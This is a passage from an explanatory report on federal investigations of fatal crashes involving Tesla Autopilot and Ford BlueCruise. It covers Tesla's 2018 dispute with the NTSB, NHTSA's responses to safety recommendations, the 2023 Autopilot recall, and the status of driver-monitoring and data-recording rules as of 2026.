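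The agency therefore admits companies as parties. A party supplies experts and in return sees investigative information early, so it can fix an urgent hazard before the final report. The NTSB's press release on Tesla's removal, reprinted by Auto Connected Car News (2018), gives the example of a sightseeing helicopter crash in New York that had led to an urgent recommendation that March. Each party agrees in writing to consult the NTSB before releasing investigative information or commenting on it publicly. *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) explains that the rule is meant to stop a party from unfairly shaping public opinion about the findings. Tesla had an obvious interest in shaping that opinion, since the investigation could find fault with its product.

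### From the first post to the removal

In its first post, on March 27, 2018, Tesla said it had not yet been able to retrieve the car's logs. It blamed the damaged highway barrier for the severity of the crash, which the NTSB's final report later supported. Tesla added that, out of respect for the family's privacy, it did not plan to share more details until the investigation ended.

Late on Friday night, March 30, three days after that statement, Tesla disclosed that Autopilot had been on. It also described the warnings to the driver and the six seconds in which the car detected no hands on the wheel.

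**April 1 and 2.** An NTSB spokesman told reporters that the agency was "unhappy with the release of investigative information by Tesla." The agency did not accuse Tesla of withholding evidence, and in remarks reported by Fortune (2018) it called the company "extremely cooperative" in its investigations. Musk replied on Twitter that NHTSA regulates cars, that the NTSB is only "an advisory body," and that Tesla would always release critical crash data immediately.

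On April 6, Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, telephoned Musk. Sumwalt gave his account of the call in a later letter, which the NTSB (2018) placed in its public docket. He told Musk that Tesla's representative had signed the party agreement and warned that the agency typically revokes party status when a company breaks the rules. Musk replied that Tesla wanted to remain a party, which Sumwalt took as a promise to comply. An NTSB spokesman later said Sumwalt had described the call as "very constructive."

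On April 10, Tesla issued a statement blaming Huang, whose family had by then hired a law firm. Tesla pointed out that, according to his family, Huang knew Autopilot was unreliable at that exact location and used it there anyway. This point about Huang's conduct was reasonable but awkward for Tesla, because it depends on Autopilot having a recurring fault.

On April 11, the NTSB learned of the statement. Sumwalt and the agency's managing director, Dennis Jones, called Musk that day and told him that Tesla was no longer a party to the investigation. Late that night, Tesla announced that it had withdrawn.

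On April 12, Sumwalt confirmed the removal in a letter to Musk, and the NTSB announced it publicly. Tesla responded in a second statement that it had withdrawn by choice. It also promised to complain to Congress and file a Freedom of Information Act request about why the agency focused on what Tesla called the safest cars in America.

### Whether Tesla withdrew or was removed

Tesla gave two dates for its withdrawal. On Wednesday, April 11, it announced that it had withdrawn "today." On Thursday it said that it had withdrawn on Tuesday, the day it issued the statement about Huang. If Tesla had already left the agreement on Tuesday, it could argue that the agreement no longer bound it when it issued the statement. Sumwalt did not mention a Tuesday withdrawal in his letter. Korosec reported that Tesla had withdrawn to preempt the NTSB's plan to expel it. The evidence favors the NTSB's account,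 although Tesla may have decided to leave before Sumwalt called.

The two sides also disagreed about the reason for the rule. Sumwalt objected that Tesla's statement was incomplete and speculated about the cause of the crash. The NTSB warned in a release, quoted by Torque News, that incomplete information often leads people to wrong assumptions about why a crash happened. Tesla answered that it could not accept an agreement that kept it silent for more than a year. It also accused the NTSB of repeatedly giving partial information to the media while preventing Tesla "from telling all the facts."

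Tesla was right that the wait would be long, as the Board did not determine a probable cause until February 2020, almost two years after the crash. But the NTSB published the basic facts in a preliminary report in early June 2018, 11 weeks after the crash. Tesla was by then free to speak but declined to comment on that report (Insurance Journal, 2018).

Tesla's argument for immediate disclosure would be stronger if its statements had helped other drivers avoid the same danger. A warning that Autosteer could follow the wrong lines at a highway exit might have done that. Tesla's statements dealt mostly with Huang's conduct and Autopilot's safety record, and the timing of the April 10 statement suggests that the threat of a lawsuit mattered too.

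### What the removal changed

According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2018), Tesla's removal meant it could lose access to some of the investigators' information before the public release, but it was free to defend Autopilot. Tesla also lost its formal role in helping investigators interpret the evidence.

The removal applied only to Mountain View. Tesla remained a party to the NTSB's investigations of the Culver City crash and a battery fire in Lake Forest, California. It promised to keep giving the agency technical assistance on Mountain View, and federal law still allowed the NTSB to subpoena its data, as it can with any company, whether or not it is a party.

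Tesla was more cautious after Jeremy Banner's death in Delray Beach. In a statement to ABC News, carried by Good Morning America, it said that shortly after the crash it had told both agencies what the car's logs showed. The statement appeared in coverage of the NTSB's preliminary report, so this time the agency's findings were already public.

### Tesla's response to the 2017 recommendations

The other five carmakers that received the NTSB's 2017 recommendations replied within the 90 days the agency allows, according to Techyes (2021), and the NTSB rated their responses acceptable. In February 2021, the NTSB listed Tesla's response to both recommendations as unacceptable.

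On October 25, 2021, Jennifer Homendy, who had succeeded Sumwalt, wrote to Musk that Tesla still had not answered. Tesla was then giving more owners a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more capable driver-assistance system that still required supervision. Krisher (2021), in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*, reports that Homendy complained Tesla was expanding access without first fixing "the very design shortcomings" behind three fatal crashes. Insurance Journal (2021) reports that she invited Musk to act on the recommendations if he was "serious about putting safety front and center."

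Tesla had, however, told the NTSB that operational limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment." This argument has some merit, since a driver can notice roadworks or faded lines that a map does not show, and Tesla's own road categories would have allowed Autopilot at Williston. But SAE's guidance, which defines the levels, treats a Level 2 system's operational design domain as limited. Tesla's manual also told drivers where not to use Autosteer, so the company did recognize limits but objected to having the car enforce them.

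Tesla changed its driver monitoring even though it did not respond to the NTSB's recommendation. It made the hands-on-wheel alerts more frequent, and in May 2021 it began using the cabin camera in some cars to detect inattentive drivers. The camera addressed the NTSB's main objection to relying on steering torque, but it came four years after the recommendation.

Tesla made such changes through software updates, which can reach owners far faster than dealer repairs. In late September 2021 it updated Autopilot to better recognize parked emergency vehicles, a weakness relevant to the Culver City crash. Morris (2021) reports in *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall* that NHTSA then asked why the company had not filed a recall, which the agency considers necessary for a safety defect even when the fix is delivered over the internet. A recall puts the defect on the public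 record and lets the regulator judge the fix. Tesla did file one for Autopilot in December 2023, conceding that the system's controls "may be insufficient" in certain circumstances, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

### The families' lawsuits

Tesla settled with Huang's family in April 2024, just before the trial, and did not disclose the terms, so no jury weighed his inattention against Autopilot's design. Banner's family also sued. A Florida judge ruled in 2023 that they could seek punitive damages, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in February 2025.

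### Katy, Texas, 2026

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver told authorities that he had been using driver assistance. Three days later Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, posted data from the car and wrote that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving by pressing the accelerator all the way down and had reached 73 mph. Stocktwits' *Tesla Under Fresh Federal Scrutiny After Model 3 Crashes Into Home* (2026) quotes a post in which Musk argued that the system drives slowly through neighborhoods.

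This resembled Tesla's conduct in 2018, but the timing differed. The NTSB opened its investigation on June 24, two days after Elluswamy's post, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026). The post therefore could not have broken a party agreement for that investigation. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the preliminary account released on July 15, lists Tesla as a party, so the post did not keep the company out of the investigation.

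The preliminary findings also supported Elluswamy's account. The driver had turned on Full Self-Driving but overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, and the car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed. This is much better evidence for Tesla than anything the company released about Huang, whose car had steered itself toward the barrier.

It is still unclear why the driver pressed the pedal. He said he had turned on the system while changing the music and then "passed out," according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in July. Avila's family is suing him and Tesla, arguing in part that the car should have detected the end of the road and stopped. The NTSB is examining the driver's engagement and the system's performance, and expects to take 12 to 24 months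 to determine a probable cause.

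## NHTSA's case, and what it did with the recommendations

For almost four years after the Williston recommendations, NHTSA declined to set limits on Level 2 systems or open a new defect investigation of Autopilot. In 2021 it began collecting crash reports and opened an investigation of Autopilot that led to a recall in 2023. By March 2026 it had not issued the standards for driver monitoring and data recording that the NTSB wanted.

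### Why NHTSA declined

NHTSA (2018) answered the Williston recommendations on February 7, 16 days after the Culver City crash. In H-17-38, the NTSB had asked it for a way to verify that carmakers limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop one. It pointed to its voluntary guidance, which focused on Levels 3 to 5 but which carmakers could apply in part to Level 2. It said it would use its enforcement powers if a pattern of defects appeared, and it asked the NTSB to close the recommendation with an "acceptable" grade.

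The NTSB disagreed. At its February 2020 hearing on Mountain View, it called NHTSA's oversight "misguided," and Board members condemned a "hands-off approach," Insurance Journal reported. By then, NHTSA had sent teams to 14 Tesla crashes in which it suspected Autopilot was on, and had taken no action against the company.

NHTSA (2020) defended itself at more length in a letter on June 22. It started from the premise that a Level 2 system assists an attentive driver but does not relieve the driver of any responsibility. The driver was still expected to respond to changing weather, light, traffic and road conditions.

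NHTSA also argued that federal safety standards must, by law, be objective and practicable. Level 2 systems differed widely between carmakers, and each could change overnight through a software update. NHTSA thought that a standard covering all of them, in all the conditions they were designed for, would be "extraordinarily challenging, if not impossible." Testing was also a problem, because if a car's software allows the system to run only on mapped public roads, inspectors can't switch it on at a test track to check its other limits safely.

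NHTSA added that it could still use its power over defects to address any unreasonable risk, but that it had not found a defect investigation of Autopilot warranted. It asked the NTSB to close both H-17-38 and H-20-2 (the request to evaluate Autopilot) as "reconsidered."

The practical objections have some force, but NHTSA made the task harder than necessary. It rejected a single method for every system and condition, when checking road type alone would have addressed the problem at Delray Beach. Carmakers can also help with testing, as Ford did in November 2024 when it simulated the operation of its driver monitoring in a stationary car for NTSB investigators to examine.

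The argument about attentive drivers is weaker because it assumes the attention that the NTSB had found missing. NHTSA conceded in the same letter that distraction might be a factor when people drive with these systems on. It also said that its defect powers depend on evidence of a risk, and that evidence may emerge only after people have crashed.

### The crash-reporting order

In the summer of 2021, NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds before the crash. The order covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to the hospital, involve a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or leave a vehicle needing a tow. It partly meets H-17-40, in which the NTSB asked for crash reports in a standard format and for the miles people drove with the systems on. The order doesn't require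 carmakers to report the mileage.

From July 2021 through December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, according to the NTSB. Ford reported 35. These counts can't show which company's system crashes more often because they don't account for the miles driven with each system on.

The counts also depend on how carmakers learn of crashes. Tesla's cars send the company data wirelessly, and 83 percent of its reports came from that data. Ford's wireless data did not include airbag deployments. The company learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from an online forum almost two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. More than half of the 2023 models from a group of large carmakers that excluded Tesla could steer themselves to stay centered in a lane, so other carmakers' low counts probably reflect many unreported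 crashes.

Tesla's count is incomplete too. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to police. A report also doesn't mean that the automation was at fault. When NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on, it found the other vehicle at fault in 165.

### The defect investigation

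NHTSA opened a defect investigation of Autopilot in August 2021 (on August 13, according to Teslarati), less than 14 months after telling the NTSB that none was warranted. It expanded the investigation in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024.

The investigation did much of what the NTSB had requested in H-20-2, but that doesn't show that the NTSB caused it. NHTSA said it opened the original investigation because of Tesla crashes at first-responder scenes, like the one at Culver City. A new president had also taken office in January 2021.

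NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets out the results. Of the 956 crashes, investigators set aside 489, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the other 467 into three types:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. These included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died.
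- In 145, the car left a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough canceled the steering but left the cruise control running, so a driver could think that the car was still steering itself.

Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the front-end crashes. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for at least ten seconds in 19. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with usable records of the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had satisfied Autopilot's checks on their attention, which supports the NTSB's complaint about steering torque. In a July 2023 crash that closely resembled Delray Beach, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning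 across a rural highway.

This is strong evidence that Autopilot failed to keep these drivers attentive, but it doesn't show that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because NHTSA studied crashes and not the trips on which drivers caught the system's mistakes. On overall safety, the NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. The study compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, and found no lower crash rate for the Level 2 cars.

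NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier." Other systems it tested let the driver adjust the steering and then automatically resumed lane centering. Autosteer resisted the driver's input and then shut off, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving. NHTSA concluded that weak checks on attention, combined with Autopilot's extensive capabilities, had left a "critical safety gap" and led to foreseeable misuse. The agency, which in 2020 had treated attention as the driver's duty, now treated Tesla's failure to secure that attention as a safety defect.

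### The recall and the inquiry into whether it worked

NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on October 16, 2023. On December 12, Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five changes:

- Drivers could choose to turn on Autopilot with a single pull. With this option selected, an accidental steering override also canceled the cruise control, so the car slowed down noticeably and alerted the driver.
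- Off the highway, the car demanded more attention as it approached traffic controls.
- The car monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week, after three or five forced shutoffs depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warnings were larger and higher on the center screen.

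Closer monitoring after activation is relevant to Jeremy Banner's crash, which happened seconds after he turned on Autosteer. But none of the five changes would have kept Autopilot off a highway with cross traffic. The recall addressed the NTSB's concern about driver attention much more than its concern about where the system could run.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated the software on 2,007,492 of the vehicles, or almost 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether the update prevented crashes.

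NHTSA already had doubts about the recall remedy when it closed the defect investigation, and it opened a new inquiry the same day, described in its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It knew of 20 crashes in updated cars: nine front-end collisions, six on slippery roads and five after accidental overrides. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, its engineers found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began.

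The single-pull option also had a weakness, because it was off by default in cars already on the road and drivers who had selected it could turn it off again, even while the car was moving. Tesla had meanwhile adjusted the sensitivity of the monitoring that followed activation. It had also issued separate updates to reduce hydroplaning crashes and high-speed collisions in turn lanes, and NHTSA asked why it had left these updates out of the recall.

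Twenty crashes show that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but it could still have made such crashes rarer. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage, separately for cars with and without the update. Tesla's answers were due on July 1, 2024, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) records that Tesla received more time for some of them that August. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by late 2026, so the inquiry is probably still open after more than two and a half years.

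### Camera monitoring in two Ford crashes

The NTSB's March 2026 report examined two crashes in which the car monitored the driver's eyes instead of steering torque. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's gaze and triggered a warning if the driver looked away for five continuous seconds.

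In San Antonio on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E traveling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been looking at his car's screen for directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, never for longer than 0.4 seconds, and each glance reset the timer. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

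In Philadelphia eight days later, a Mach-E traveling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stopped cars and killed both their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone, but the car's camera had classified her as looking at the windshield. Investigators seated another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system consistently recorded him as watching the road.

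Stricter tests already exist. Euro NCAP, whose ratings are voluntary, expects a warning when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The Ford driver in San Antonio would have exceeded that limit. But more warnings might not have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford driver had already received two in the 30 seconds before the crash and had gone back to looking at the screen.

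The NTSB still judged Ford's approach better than relying on torque alone. It also praised Ford for restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways with ramps, though BlueCruise's hands-on mode had no such restriction. The hands-free restriction shows that a carmaker can enforce a road limit in software. But if regulators require a camera without specifying what it must detect, a system as easy to satisfy as Ford's could meet the requirement.

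Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, returned to the language of 2020 in a press release from the NTSB (2026): "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology." The Board issued four new recommendations to federal agencies and two to Ford. H-26-1 asks the Department of Transportation for guidelines on the design of Level 2 systems. The other three ask NHTSA to require:

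- automatic notice to the manufacturer of any crash that it must report (H-26-2);
- recording of Level 2 data, including alerts and system faults (H-26-3);
- driver monitoring that catches repeated short distractions and can distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it (H-26-4).

In letters sent on April 14, the NTSB (2026) asked for replies within 90 days.

### Where the recommendations stand

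In the March 2026 report, the NTSB also graded NHTSA's work on the older recommendations. It closed the three on crash data, H-17-37, H-17-39 and H-17-40, and graded NHTSA's work on them unacceptable. In 2024 NHTSA had extended the period that crash recorders must cover from 5 seconds to 20, but it did not require them to record anything about automation. It had planned another rule that might have done so, but dropped it in 2025. The European Union has required new car models to record the status of their safety systems since 2022. H-26-3 replaces all three, and the NTSB graded NHTSA's work on it unacceptable from the start.

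The NTSB was more generous about driver monitoring, closing H-20-3 and H-20-4 as acceptable and replacing them with H-26-4. NHTSA had not written a standard here either, but the NTSB gave it credit for its continuing research. NHTSA had also told the NTSB in July 2025 that it could develop standards without SAE International, which had shown little interest. That claim weakens NHTSA's 2020 argument about practicability, at least for driver monitoring.

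NHTSA (2024) asked the NTSB to close H-15-4, an older request for collision-avoidance tests at higher speeds. NHTSA had issued a rule requiring cars to brake automatically for a vehicle ahead and avoid hitting it at up to 50 mph without the driver's help. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. The rule is relevant to crashes like Culver City, but it does not set tests for highway barriers or crossing trucks, which the NTSB requested in H-20-1.

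H-17-38 is most likely still open, nine years after the NTSB issued it. The NTSB did not regrade it in 2026. NHTSA listed it as open in June 2026, but that list was out of date, since it also included the five recommendations that the NTSB had closed in March.

| Recommendation | NHTSA's reply | Action taken | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-15-4: collision-avoidance tests at higher speeds | 2020: research under way; 2024: asked to close as acceptable | Automatic braking rule, 2024 | On NHTSA's open list, June 2026 |
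| H-17-37 (to the Department of Transportation, which delegated it) and H-17-39: define and record automation data | Work with SAE and others on data standards | Longer crash recordings, without automation data | Closed, unacceptable; replaced by H-26-3 |
| H-17-38: verify limits on where Level 2 systems run | 2018: no plans; 2020: impractical, asked to close | No verification method | Not regraded in 2026; probably open |
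| H-17-40: standard reports of crashes and miles | Research into a reporting format | 2021 crash-reporting order, without miles | Closed, unacceptable; replaced by H-26-3 |
| H-20-1: test for barriers, crossing vehicles and other obstacles | Research first, ratings perhaps later | Draft test procedures, including cross traffic | On NHTSA's open list, June 2026 |
| H-20-2: evaluate Autopilot for defects | No investigation warranted; asked to close | Investigation, recall and follow-up inquiry | Open, acceptable |
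| H-20-3 and H-20-4: set and require driver-monitoring standards | Research and contact with SAE | Research, but no standard | Closed, acceptable; replaced by H-26-4 |
| H-26-1 (to the Department of Transportation): Level 2 design guidelines | Due by mid-July 2026 | New request | Issued March 2026 |
| H-26-2: automatic crash notice to manufacturers | Due by mid-July 2026 | New request | Issued March 2026 |
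| H-26-3: record Level 2 data | Due by mid-July 2026 | No requirement as of March 2026 | Open, unacceptable |
| H-26-4: require effective driver monitoring | Due by mid-July 2026 | Research continuing as of March 2026 | Open, awaiting response |
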